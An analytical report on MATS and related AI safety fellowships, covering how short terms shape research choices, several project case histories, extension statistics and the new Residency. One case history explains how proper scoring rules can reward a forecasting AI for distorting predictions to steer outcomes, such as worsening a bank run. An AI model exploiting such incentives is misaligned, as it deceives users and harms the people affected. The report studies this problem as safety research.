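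The critic was right that MATS preferred work with clear feedback, because Kidd said so openly. We can't judge from the shares whether this was a mistake, because that depends on how valuable the other projects would have been. If Kidd is right about the benefits of contact with reality, a well-run program with unlimited time would also devote a large share of its projects to evaluations. Neither mentioned that the term lasted only eight weeks.

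### Mentors and organizers

The most obvious alternative explanation is that fellows work on the same subjects as the mentors who selected them. In the same discussion, MATS said it had put out a broad call for mentors and accepted all but about two of the people who offered to mentor that summer.

Accepting the two rejected mentors would not have satisfied the critic. Fifteen mentors shared 60 fellows, an average of four each. Suppose MATS had given each rejected mentor four fellows to work on speculative subjects, and had taken all eight places from evaluations and interpretability. If each fellow had one project and no project covered both evaluations and interpretability, the combined share of those two subjects would have fallen from 53% to 40%, still well above the critic's 27%.

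MATS could have changed the mix of subjects more by redistributing places among its mentors. It was short of money that summer and couldn't give every mentor as many fellows as they wanted, so its executives allocated places where they thought one more fellow would be most valuable. Their judgment about research therefore affected each subject's share, even though they turned almost nobody away.

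The length of the term could also have discouraged mentors from volunteering. A researcher who needs six months to explain an agenda to a newcomer has little reason to offer an eight-week project, and so would not appear among MATS's applicants. Some theorists did mentor that summer, including Wentworth, who later wrote the essay on streetlighting. To find out how many researchers the short term deters, a survey could ask those who have never applied whether they would supervise someone for a year.

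One popular mentor can change a cohort's figures considerably. In winter 2023-24, 52% of presentations were on interpretability, which is about 33 if each of the 63 fellows gave one. Without Nanda's ten fellows, the share would have been 23 out of 53, or 43%. By summer 2025 MATS had 57 mentors for 98 fellows, fewer than two fellows per mentor, so any one mentor probably had less influence on the total.

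MATS also broadened its range of subjects without making the term much longer. Its *Stream overview* for winter 2026 lists streams in biosecurity, systems security, policy and governance, and strategy and forecasting, as well as empirical and theoretical work. The main term was still 10 to 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. Organizers can evidently change the mix of subjects by recruiting different mentors.

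A program's subjects can depend on what its organizers study or believe. The fellows described in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) worked on AI governance from January to April because that is what GovAI studies. AI Safety Camp ran from January to April 2025. Under a heading for work on stopping or pausing AI, AI Safety Camp (2025) lists a project to help expand PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one of the camp's two organizers explained that they had split an earlier camp into two streams and accepted projects independently because they had different beliefs about AI risk.

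Fellows on longer programs don't necessarily choose slower subjects. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months, which is still short but about seven weeks longer than a ten-week program, and its fellows' work is just as empirical. Their projects fit the company's research priorities and cover subjects including mechanistic interpretability, AI control, security and model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally).

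### Funders, applicants and the wider field

Funders influence which mentors MATS takes on, so Kidd asked readers to suggest other large funders so that MATS could make more speculative bets. Rocket and colleagues say that MATS's funding depends partly on what funders think of its mentors, so funders' enthusiasm also affects the size of a cohort.

Funders don't always favour quick work, however. A donor who gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, an interdisciplinary research program, wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that large AI safety funders had been moving away from both agent foundations and interpretability. Interpretability experiments can be very quick, while agent foundations is among the slowest kinds of AI safety research, so a preference for fast feedback would not easily explain a move away from both.

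Applicants also bring their own interests, which the published lists of interpretability projects may have shaped. A subject can lose places when too few good candidates apply. In summer 2023, one mentor accepted nobody because no application met their standards.

MATS's selection methods may strengthen the preference for empirical work. For winter 2023-24, it paid for some applicants to empirical streams to take programming tests. Of the fellows it accepted, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. People who program very well have good reason to choose projects that use this skill, whatever the length of the term.

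PIBBSS also runs a short summer fellowship, which lasted from June to September in 2024, but it looks for more senior academics from a range of disciplines. According to PIBBSS, the greater seniority of that year's fellows led to more sophisticated and complete research. One of the main results it reported was still in mechanistic interpretability, which suggests that the subject appeals to experienced researchers as well as beginners.

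Permanent researchers have also been moving towards quicker feedback. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Lewis Smith and six others, describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and measures its progress with empirical feedback. It has no ten-week deadline, but its preferences and those of MATS fellows partly come from the same people, because Nanda, who leads the team, and Conmy, who belongs to it, also mentor at MATS. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, Nanda began to change his mind in mid-2024.

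Fellows' subjects could be compared with those of the whole field using Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which catalogues the field's research agendas and papers. However, its compilers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", so the catalogue probably omits much of the slow and confusing research that fellows might be avoiding. Fellows could therefore look typical of the field even if they avoid such research far more than other researchers do.

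Fellowships also influence the field they would be compared with. In early 2024, MATS had about 60 fellows at a time and estimated that the field had around 500 technical researchers. It worried that supporting too many mentors with one research style might accidentally steer the whole field. If former fellows keep working on what they studied at MATS, the field's subjects will come to resemble the fellowship's.

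### Isolating the length of the term

The best test would be an experiment with the same mentors and applicant pool. A program would randomly assign successful applicants to ten weeks or a year, and tell them which before they discussed projects. Reviewers who didn't know the lengths would then judge how soon each proposed project could produce an informative result, and whether it addressed the target problem or a proxy. They would assess the proposals as well as the finished work, because people with a year could finish larger projects even if they started with the same question.

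A much simpler version would ask half the mentors to write down three projects for a ten-week fellow and the other half to write down three for a one-year fellow. Mentors asked for both lists might exaggerate the difference. If the one-year projects differed only in using more models or larger datasets, the term would be affecting scope. If they addressed different questions, the term would probably be affecting the choice of problem.

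MATS has changed the length of its program, which allows a weaker test without creating a new program. Six mentors took part in both the eight-week summer of 2023 and the ten-week winter that followed: Jesse Clifton, Hubinger, Jeffrey Ladish, Nanda, Lee Sharkey and Alex Turner. Comparing each mentor's projects across the two cohorts would remove the effect of MATS recruiting different people, but not the effect of six months of progress in AI, which gave everyone new things to study.

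The three latest cohorts are better for this purpose, because the term went from twelve weeks in summer 2026 to ten in the autumn and returns to twelve in winter 2027. If the same mentors supervise quicker projects in the autumn than in either twelve-week term, a steady trend in the field could not explain it, although a difference between the seasons' applicants might. The main difficulty is that two weeks is a small change. With about 100 fellows in each cohort, chance could easily produce a difference of ten percentage points between two cohorts, so only a surprisingly large effect would be detectable.

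## How single projects grew or shrank

The fellowship projects with the fullest histories are mostly the ones that succeeded. If 100 fellows each start with a small question and three of the projects become well known, those three histories can make growth look normal, because the other 97 fellows have little reason to write theirs. The histories below show how a project can grow, but not how often that happens. Three of them ended in well-known papers, and the others involve work that fellows dropped or had not yet published.

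### Honest forecasts

An oracle is a proposed kind of AI system that only makes predictions. Its developers could train it with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters the highest average score when they state the probability they believe. The rule works only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. A newspaper that predicts a bank run, for example, may cause one by prompting readers to withdraw their money.

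Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson studied at MATS, around the time of its summer 2022 cohort, whether an AI system that maximizes its score would at least report a *fixed point*, meaning a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Hubinger mentored both, and Leo Gao also mentored Hudson. Treutlein and Hudson's first write-up, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, considers a single forecast of a single yes-or-no event. They chose this case for simplicity and planned to study more outcomes later.

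A small example shows the problem. Let p be the published probability of a bank run and q the real probability once people have read the forecast. Suppose the honest forecast is 70%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast makes a run a quarter of a point more likely:

q = 0.70 + 0.25 × (p − 0.70)

Under the quadratic rule, one of the two standard rules in the write-up, the average score is:

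Score = 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

If the AI system publishes 70%, q is also 70% and the score is 0.790. If it publishes 80%, q rises to 72.5% and the score is 0.795, the highest available. The inaccuracy lowers the score a little, but the outcome has become easier to predict, which raises the score by more. The rule therefore rewards the system for exaggerating by 7.5 points and making a bank run more likely.

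Treutlein and Hudson proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this flaw in some situations. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best score is almost never the honest one. When each point in the forecast moves the real probability by a quarter of a point, the forecast's error can reach 12.5 points under the quadratic rule and about 5 under the logarithmic rule. They also designed scoring rules that can make the error as small as desired, as long as the forecast's influence has a known limit.

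A second write-up, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues, 28 January 2023), studied a different way to train the system. The system adjusts its forecast as if the real probability were fixed, then sees how people react, and repeats. Under suitable conditions this leads to an honest forecast, because the training never rewards the system for changing the outcome.

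By the end of May, the team had combined both write-ups into a paper, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). According to the paper, Treutlein and Hudson did most of their work on it at MATS. The team published it that year at the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence conference.

In the first write-up, the team expected versions of their results to hold for more than two outcomes. The paper that came out of the extra months proves that the special scoring rules can't be extended this way. With three or more outcomes, every proper rule permits some error, which grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is small. The team also simulated 1,000 random cases with five outcomes, and 948 finished running. The average distance between the reported and real probabilities was 0.10,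 on a scale where complete confidence in the wrong outcome would be 1.41.

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, even with only two outcomes, any rule that nearly removes the error has to reward accuracy far more for some forecasts than for others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. If the project had ended with the first write-up, the theorem would have been correct, but readers would have been too hopeful that someone could use it.

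After the first write-up, the team also learned from a colleague, Alexander Pan, that machine learning researchers had been studying a more general version of the problem since 2020, under the name *performative prediction*. Most of the results in the write-up had counterparts in that research, and the paper explains in detail what is new. Fellows who had to finish in ten weeks could easily have missed the earlier work.

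The project narrowed its scope but kept its target problem. The theorems apply to any system that maximizes its score, however capable, so they don't rely on a toy system resembling a real one. They assume that training produces a system that tries to maximize its score, which is a separate question. Oesterheld and colleagues also admit to taking a simplistic view of safety, in which incentives to be honest are good and all others are bad, even though an honest forecast of a disaster can help to cause it.

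Other researchers were still working on the problem two years later. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) proved another impossibility result and identified two ways around it in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

### From a maze to language models

In early 2023, Alex Turner's stream studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese, to learn how to discover what goals an AI system has. A system can appear to share its developers' goals during training, then competently pursue a different goal in a new situation.

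The maze network was a convenient example because its failure was already known. An earlier team had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. According to *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), Turner proposed and supervised the project, and MATS supported two of the lead researchers, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer. The fellows therefore began with a question, a trained network and a proposal that Nanda had already commented on.

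The team first tried to predict which way the mouse would go. Using three measurements of distance in each maze, they were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. This modest improvement suggests that the network's choice depends on the maze and isn't random.

They then found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network were active at the location of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the mouse's behaviour, the team replaced their activity with activity recorded in a different maze. The most likely move at the point where the two routes divide changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

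The team could often send the mouse towards a chosen location by changing a single number out of 32,768. But moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it that the team hadn't found.

Turner also suggested a simpler intervention, the "cheese vector". The team recorded the network's internal activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, then subtracted the second recording from the first. When they subtracted this difference from the network's activity during a run, the mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

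Turner says the idea dates from January 2023. After seeing it work on only a few mazes, Turner put a 60% chance on it being important for language models. In August 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues reported in *Activation Addition* that they had steered language models in much the same way. For example, they took the difference between a model's internal activity on the words "Love" and "Hate" and added it while the model was writing. The method needs only one pair of prompts and no further training. Mini was again one of the researchers.

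It took more people to turn the forum post into a paper. Turner credits David Udell with the post that formed the paper's basis, Monte MacDiarmid with additional experiments, and Gavin Leech with technical writing. The team also became more confident that steering left the model's other abilities intact.

A year later, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner and Hubinger, calculated steering vectors by averaging over many pairs of examples, such as factual and made-up answers (*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, 2024). Turner and a colleague at Google DeepMind tried to use the method to raise the benchmark scores of Gemini, the company's language model, but got a negative result.

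The maze network was a proxy for the AI systems that people worry about. The technique carried over to those systems, but the finding about goals didn't, because being able to make a language model more affectionate is little evidence of whether it has several competing goals, as the maze network seemed to. Turner's stream therefore gained a widely used tool but made less progress on the question that had led to the maze work.

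### Testing how researchers score sparse autoencoders

Adam Karvonen and Can Rager joined Nanda's stream in summer 2024, when the main term was ten weeks, and worked on how to evaluate sparse autoencoders. According to MATS's *Adam Karvonen*, they were due to release their set of tests, SAEBench, during the extension. The SAEBench paper appeared in March 2025, and ICML accepted it that year.

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity at any moment as a combination of a few "features", chosen from thousands. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, such as a profession or a language. Nobody has a list of the right features, so researchers train the basic version to minimize:

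‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

In this formula, x is the original activity, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and h lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers had mostly judged new designs on this same trade-off, by how accurately each design reconstructed the activity with a given number of features.

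This score can be very misleading. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder with unlimited features could have a separate feature for every possible state of the network. It could then reconstruct the activity perfectly using only one feature at a time, but people would learn nothing from it.

The team trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and evaluated them on eight measures. In one test, a classifier meant to identify people's professions has also learned to rely on their gender. Researchers find the features most closely linked to gender and switch them off. If the autoencoder has cleanly separated gender from profession, the classifier should become better at identifying professions.

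Another test checks for odd gaps in what a feature covers. A feature for words beginning with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, because other features respond to those words instead. A researcher who relied on that feature would unknowingly be wrong about the missing words.

The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features at once, did slightly worse than some others on the usual reconstruction score. But it did best on five of the eight measures at the typical number of active features. Matryoshka designs beat the others by 30% to 40% on the profession test and the test for gaps. Researchers who chose a design by its reconstruction score would have rejected one that was better at separating concepts.

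Karvonen and colleagues also report results that limit this conclusion. The Matryoshka design's advantage on the profession test disappeared on a much smaller language model, and simpler methods outperformed sparse autoencoders on several tasks. The team also wanted to test whether the autoencoders could help remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but the model performed well enough on only one of the existing sets of test questions.

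SAEBench built on earlier work. The profession test extends a method developed by Samuel Marks, who helped supervise the project, and Karvonen and Marks had worked on the software library used to train the autoencoders. In 2024 Karvonen and Rager had also co-written a paper that scored autoencoders on board games, where researchers know the right features. The SAEBench paper has 15 authors, several of whom built individual tests, and a MATS staff member helped manage the project.

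The target problem was whether sparse autoencoders help people understand language models. SAEBench shows that one popular proxy is a poor guide to several other measures, but most of those are proxies too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes SAEBench's measures as proxies and examines whether researchers can rely on them.

David Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, later co-wrote *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which argues that current benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to show which design improvements work. The paper uses artificial data in which the right features are known, and again finds that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee good features. This result supports SAEBench's main finding, but the noise suggests caution about its rankings of similar designs.

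The extension let Karvonen and Rager finish a large benchmark, but they stayed with a subject that Nanda later lost enthusiasm for. The project may still have been worthwhile, because a better benchmark could help researchers discover that a tool is disappointing. But their case shows that a project can grow a lot without anyone reconsidering whether it has the right subject.

### Dropped experiments and unpublished work

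Boyd Kane, who wrote *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, was in Turner's stream from January to March 2026. Kane and the other fellows spent about five of the twelve weeks on small experiments, looking for a project that excited them. Kane believed most streams spent no more than two weeks on this. Five weeks would be half of a ten-week term.

The fellows presented their results every Thursday, and the mentors often persuaded them to abandon an experiment. Kane found it "a little soul-crushing" but very educational to learn that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. The mentors also encouraged fellows to pursue their own ideas, be more ambitious and work faster.

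Other researchers were already working on some of the good ideas. Kane learned of two such cases in conversation over dinner, and thinks both ideas would have become dead ends without those conversations. In the honest-forecast project, Treutlein and Hudson discovered overlapping work only after publishing their first results. A fellow working alone would probably have found it even later.

Coding agents caused other failures. Kane tried to supervise four substantial experiments at a time, each run by Anthropic's model Claude, and all four had critical errors in their logic. Two at a time was manageable. Faster experiments don't help much if the fellow has no time to check them. Kane also wanted blind reviews, in which the reviewer has to guess what behaviour a set of examples shows, but Claude often gave the reviewer a file named after the behaviour, which made the test worthless.

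After the main term, Kane and a co-author submitted a paper to NeurIPS. Kane then planned to use the extension to add stronger results and to look for a job. Kane doesn't describe the abandoned ideas, so readers can't tell whether they were more ambitious than the one that was kept.

A project can also seem to have failed because nobody has published it yet. *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects Q3 2025* describes several side projects by a MATS fellow who was spending most of their time with Redwood Research, building a setting for AI control experiments. The fellow wasn't ready to write about the main project because Redwood has a high standard for publication. They called the side projects "minor" because readers had objected when an earlier post described negative, trivial and inconclusive results as "failed".

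One reader liked the side projects but found it hard to call them safety research, and thought their main value was building general machine-learning skills. Anyone judging the fellow by this post would conclude that they worked on small questions only loosely related to safety. The bias towards famous projects makes fellowships look more ambitious than they are, but slow publication can have the opposite effect for a particular fellow.

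### What the projects needed in order to grow

| Project | First question | What already existed | Time to a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts | One forecast of one yes-or-no event | Established theory of scoring rules | Under a year from summer 2022 |
| Maze network | Which goals one small network has | Turner's proposal and a trained network | About nine months |
| SAEBench | How to evaluate one kind of tool | Marks's method, software and earlier tests | About nine months from summer 2024 |
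| Kane's project | Chosen after five weeks of exploration | Support for the fellows' own ideas | Submitted within months of the term |

The honest-forecast project is the best example of a small question that grew without changing its target. It started with the simplest case, and each later step made the result more general. Generalizing in steps is easier in mathematics, where a proof for two outcomes often shows what to try for three. Studying more mazes would not have led to language models in the same way, so Turner had to guess that the technique would work on a very different kind of network.

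Existing ideas and tools saved the teams a lot of time. If Mini and Grietzer had had to come up with the maze project and train the network themselves, they might have spent most of the term preparing. Treutlein and Hudson needed no special equipment, but they relied on a 2007 theorem that describes every proper scoring rule. Kane's group had to find its own question, which left about seven weeks to work on it.

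None of the three published projects reached its final form within a main term. Each also gained people as it grew, so the extra months can't fully explain the growth. More time doesn't reliably lead fellows to exceed their goals, either. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, fellows in that four-month extension were evenly split between those who fell short of their initial goals, those who met them and those who exceeded them.

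## What extensions and longer placements change

Fellows can apply to MATS for an extension after the main term. In 2023 and 2024 it lasted four months, and MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the research plan, and whether the fellow had secured funding elsewhere, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Rocket and colleagues say that outside funding mattered because it meant someone independent had evaluated the research. The plan seems to have mattered least, since MATS only occasionally used its grade in the decision.

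Most fellows had to make their case to funders before they had results. In winter 2023-24, many reused parts of their midway plan in grant applications. The extension began on 1 April, 17 days after the term ended, so funders were often judging work that was only a few weeks old. They can't have expected a finished paper, although encouraging early results must have helped.

Fellows still need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, but MATS now arranges the funding itself, and the extension has grown to six or twelve months. For the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS advertised a stipend of $7,680 a month during the extension and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. A fellow with a slow project therefore has one fewer party to persuade and gets more time if the extension is approved.

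### How many fellows get an extension

MATS's figures sometimes refer to fellows who applied for an extension and sometimes to all fellows, which can make a large difference.

| Cohort | All fellows | Applied | Accepted | Share of applicants | Share of all fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 33 | 25 | 76% | 42% |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 50 | 36 | 72% | 57% |
| Recent cohorts, as of 2026 | | | | About 80% | "Over 80%" |

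Between the first two cohorts, the acceptance rate for extension applications fell slightly, but the share of fellows who got an extension rose from 42% to 57% because many more of them applied. Two winter applications were still pending when Rocket and colleagues published their figures. MATS still counted 36 fellows in its later study of that extension, so neither application seems to have added to the total.

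MATS has published two extension figures for 2026 that are hard to reconcile. In its answers to applicants' questions, it gives an acceptance rate of about 80% "amongst fellows who apply", but in its announcement for the autumn cohort, it says that over 80% of fellows receive an extension. Both figures could be right only if almost every fellow applied. More likely, the figure in the announcement also covers only those who applied. If fellows applied at the same rate as in winter 2023-24, an 80% acceptance rate would give an extension to about 63% of the cohort. On its page for summer 2026, MATS more cautiously offers one to "some fellows".

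Dropping the funding requirement may have helped more people than the acceptance rate suggests. The rate rose only from 72% to about 80%, but fellows in the earlier cohorts who expected no grant may not have applied.

### What fellows did with four months in 2024

The most detailed evidence on extensions comes from MATS's study of its extension from 1 April to 25 July 2024. Henning Bartsch, the study's main author, used a survey near the end, which 16 of the 36 fellows answered, and a survey and interviews with 18 fellows about five months later. Most of those who answered the first survey had worked in the London office, although almost half of all the fellows worked remotely. MATS says the findings matched its staff's observations, but the staff had helped run the program.

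Fellows generally said that after ten weeks they were just building momentum and were far from publishable results. They described the main term as a "melting pot of ideas" where they learned about the field and started a project. During the extension, they finished their experiments and turned the results into papers. Many said the extension was often the only part of MATS in which they produced legible work. All of them worked full-time, and nobody dropped out.

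About 75% of the fellows published their research in some form, such as a paper, a blog post or released code. MATS also reports that 57% published more formally, but defines this figure in two ways. In the summary, it is the share of those who published whose work got into a conference, which would be about 43% of the whole cohort. In the main text, it is the share of the whole cohort who published a peer-reviewed paper. The two definitions give about 15 and 21 people if the figures cover all 36 fellows, or about eight and ten if they cover only the 18 who took part in the follow-up.

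The 75% is a little higher than the 68% in MATS's alumni survey, but the comparison is very weak evidence about the effect of the extension itself. Mentors and funders had already selected the extension fellows as promising, while many of the alumni had been out of the program longer and so had more time to publish. In a group of 18, seven percentage points is also only about one person.

The equal split between fellows who fell short of their goals, met them and exceeded them is even harder to interpret, because MATS did not report what the goals were. A fellow who got halfway to solving a large problem would count as falling short, while one who planned a workshop paper and got it into a major conference would count as exceeding their goals. If the extension had encouraged fellows to attempt larger problems, more of them might have fallen short.

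### More time for the same question

An extension could offset the pressure to choose small problems by giving fellows time to finish a large project. It could also encourage them to start a long project, or let them replace a poor question with a better one. The 2024 study strongly supports the first effect, since almost all the fellows wanted the extension so they could continue their existing work, and most used it for that.

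A fellow who starts a long project has to rely on the extra months from the beginning. The study gives no example of someone who chose a project in January because they expected to have until July. The fellows who talked about momentum might have picked the same questions if they had expected to stop in March, and then left the work unfinished. If so, the extension helped them but didn't affect their choice of project.

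Fellows now have better reason to plan ahead. A fellow who started in autumn 2026 and received a twelve-month extension would have about 62 weeks in all, including the ten-week main term. MATS tells applicants about the extension and its high acceptance rate before they arrive. It also says that fellows in the stream run by Anthropic's researchers frequently receive funding and mentorship afterwards to complete their project, usually as a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. A fellow who believes this can reasonably choose a project that won't fit into ten weeks.

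Some fellows also used the extension to explore. Sara Price called the extension perhaps the most valuable part of MATS, partly because it gave fellows more time to explore independently and work with people from other streams. Others valued research managers' help with setting and prioritizing directions. MATS wanted to keep the extension flexible so that fellows could still choose their own direction, so fellows had some freedom to change course. The study counts publications and jobs but not changes of topic, so it is unclear how many fellows abandoned their original question.

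Changing the question would also have been awkward. MATS had accepted fellows partly based on an existing plan, and their funders had often paid for that same project. Mentors were usually less involved than during the main term, and former fellows advised new ones to prepare for the mentor's absence. A fellow who wanted to start again would therefore have had less expert help judging the new question. Some fellows also felt isolated, which would have made it harder to test ideas on other people.

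### Conference deadlines

Two deadlines strongly influenced how fellows spent the four months. NeurIPS papers were due on 22 May, and papers for an ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability were due on 29 May. A fellow aiming for NeurIPS therefore had a little over seven weeks from the start of the extension to finish, less time than in the main term.

MATS concluded that many fellows would benefit from aligning their timelines with conference deadlines, and it suggested that future extensions align project scope with those deadlines too. This is good advice for a fellow who has a nearly finished experiment and no paper, but it again gives a fellow who is deciding what to study next a reason to choose a question with a quick answer.

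However, a conference deadline is less final than the end of a fellowship. Most fellows with six or twelve months who miss one deadline will have at least one more chance to submit, usually to another conference a few months later. They can also publish one part of a large project while continuing with the rest. Deadlines will probably do the least harm to projects that divide into publishable parts, and the most to projects whose approach can't be tested until near the end.

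Fellows also had good career reasons to aim for publications. In the survey near the end of the extension, at least 60% worried that they might lack the technical skill and experience for the jobs they wanted, including the research experience to be credible. Almost all hoped to join an existing safety organization, and three of the 18 people in the follow-up were unemployed. When MATS asked former fellows for advice, some recommended publishing and building a reputation. The extension gave fellows four more months but little more job security, so they may have remained about as cautious as before, like the untenured researchers in the earlier survey on grants.

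If a problem is too large for one fellow's term, several fellows could work on it one after another. But MATS found that some new fellows extended an earlier fellow's research without knowing that person or being introduced to them. An early conversation could have saved them several weeks of a ten-week term. MATS thought research managers could make these introductions within the projects they handled, but that doing so across whole cohorts would be difficult.

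### The chance that unfinished work continues

In the earlier worked example, the choice between a clean project and a hard one depended on q, the chance that a fellow with unfinished work gets an extension. The hard project was the better choice when q was above about 0.48. The acceptance figures alone aren't enough to calculate q, but combined with the 2024 study they give a rough lower limit.

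Fifty fellows applied that winter, so at most 50 applicants had unfinished work. If U is the number of fellows whom MATS accepted with unfinished work, then among applicants:

q ≥ U / 50

For q to reach 0.48, at least 24 of the 36 accepted fellows must have had unfinished work. Since fellows generally said they were far from publishable results after ten weeks, the true number was probably higher. If it was 30, q was at least 0.60. MATS evidently didn't reserve extensions for fellows who had finished a paper.

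The same finding also lowers the required q. The worked example gave the clean project an 80% chance of being finished by week 10, which looks too optimistic if "finished" means ready to publish. Suppose instead that the chance is 20% for the clean project and 2% for the hard one, with the same overall chances of finishing by the end of the extension. The hard project then becomes the better choice once q exceeds about 0.20, because the clean project loses most of its advantage when it, too, is unlikely to be finished within the main term.

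However, fellows with "unfinished" projects can be in very different positions. One may have promising results from two experiments and need a third, while another has learned only that the problem is confusing. Suppose 40 of the 50 applicants had promising results and MATS accepted 34 of them, or 85%. If the other ten had little to show and MATS accepted two, the overall acceptance rate would still be 72%. A newcomer considering a hard problem should then expect a q much closer to 0.20 than to 0.85, because hard problems are more likely to leave them with little to show.

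Applicants are also a self-selected group. Thirteen fellows didn't apply that winter, and 27 didn't in summer 2023. Some had jobs or degrees to return to, but others may have had weak results and expected a rejection. If so, a typical fellow with unfinished work had a lower chance of acceptance than a typical applicant with unfinished work. MATS could settle much of this by having reviewers record, before each decision, whether the fellow had a main result, a promising partial result or neither. Publishing the acceptance rate for each category would help new fellows judge how risky it is to start something large.

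### The MATS Residency

In August 2026 MATS announced a longer placement called the Residency, which lasts from 6 to 24 months. MATS says it is for foundational problems, such as overseeing AI systems whose work is beyond human review, which its *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes as challenges that "take years, not weeks". MATS also says it wants residents to take risks, and accepts that some projects won't achieve their original goals. By creating the Residency, MATS has in effect acknowledged that some important questions don't fit into its ten- to twelve-week fellowship.

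MATS plans to accept up to 30 residents a year and pay each of them $155,000 to $285,000 annually. At the autumn 2026 rate, an extension stipend would come to about $92,000 over a full year. A resident also has more security than an extension fellow, particularly with a two-year place, so career worries should push them less towards quick results. MATS's *One program, three ways to contribute* describes three tracks.

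| Track | Length | Intended for | Early work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 6 to 24 months | Experienced researchers who are moving into AI safety or need a longer period of support | Newcomers to the field spend three weeks reframing an earlier piece of work around a safety threat |
| Anchor | 1 to 2 years | People who want a staff research position instead of a PhD or postdoc | A proposed research agenda within four weeks |
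| Incubation | 6 to 24 months | Founders of new research agendas or organizations | A 90-day plan that includes reasons to stop |

The selection criteria favour large problems. MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates* says that reviewers judge proposals above all by how much the work could reduce catastrophic risk, and look for foundational questions that take years to yield results. Under the marking scheme for the 2024 research plan, by contrast, fellows earned many of their points by making the plan specific and attainable. Applicants to the Residency also say what they would do if they didn't get a place. Comparing those answers with what rejected applicants later did could give MATS valuable evidence on project choice.

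Early projects on the Bridge track could conflict with this preference for importance. Newcomers to the field start with something they have already done and look for a safety threat it might be relevant to. This quickly makes use of a physicist's or lawyer's expertise, but the first project then begins with a method instead of a target problem. MATS presents the exercise as a way to find an initial direction, so residents have time to move on to something more important.

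Incubation applicants have to say what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop their project in the first 90 days. This makes an ambitious project less risky, because the resident has decided in advance when to give up and doesn't have to defend a failing idea for two years.

MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard* explains that residents complete their research in blocks, which typically last twelve weeks. This is the same length as MATS's longer main terms, so residents still work to a similar timetable. At the end of each block, they submit a summary of their work, the evidence it has produced and their objectives for the next block. A panel of staff and advisers reviews the summary for "reviewable evidence and demonstrated progress". Someone who stays for two years would go through about eight blocks.

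The effect of the reviews will depend on what the panel accepts as progress. If a resident shows in twelve weeks that a promising approach can't work, that should count, because others can examine the evidence. A resident who has spent the time becoming less confused may have much less to submit. MATS says residents keep control of their direction and that advisers are a resource rather than oversight. But advisers can also recommend whether support should continue, which gives residents a reason to have something presentable every three months.

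The Residency also does little for newcomers directly, because MATS wants experienced researchers with a substantial body of work. That work can be confidential or unpublished, but someone who hopes to win a place after a fellowship still needs to produce something reviewers can judge. The prospect of two years on a large problem could therefore encourage fellows to complete a few smaller ones first.

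Long research agendas can also begin in a short fellowship. MATS lists sparse autoencoders and developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal structure forms during training, among the agendas that grew out of its program. The Incubation track is meant to make such cases more common. Researchers can't yet compare the results, because MATS will make its final offers in late December 2026 and the first residents will start in early 2027. Any who stay the full two years will finish in 2029.

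### Asking for a different product

A program can make room for large problems without lasting longer if it asks for a research proposal instead of a result. *PIBBSS research residency 2026* describes a six-week placement in which researchers do mathematical work on AI alignment and finish with a detailed research proposal. The organizers then help them submit it to funders, who could support a new research group or further work at a university.

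In six weeks, a fellow may be able to explain why a problem that needs three years matters, try a first approach and propose what to do next. They don't have to replace the problem with a smaller one to complete the program. But a proposal is much easier to write than to carry out, and a fellow who only plans an experiment may not learn that the whole idea is wrong until someone has funded the work. Spending the six weeks on the experiment itself might reveal this sooner.

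Anthropic shortened its fellowship but continued to ask for much the same output. When it introduced the program, it planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months starting in March 2025, and wanted each to produce a paper as first or joint first author. Fellows now have four months, which is still longer than ten weeks, but they need a research question that will lead to something publishable by a fixed date.

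### Results from Anthropic's fellows

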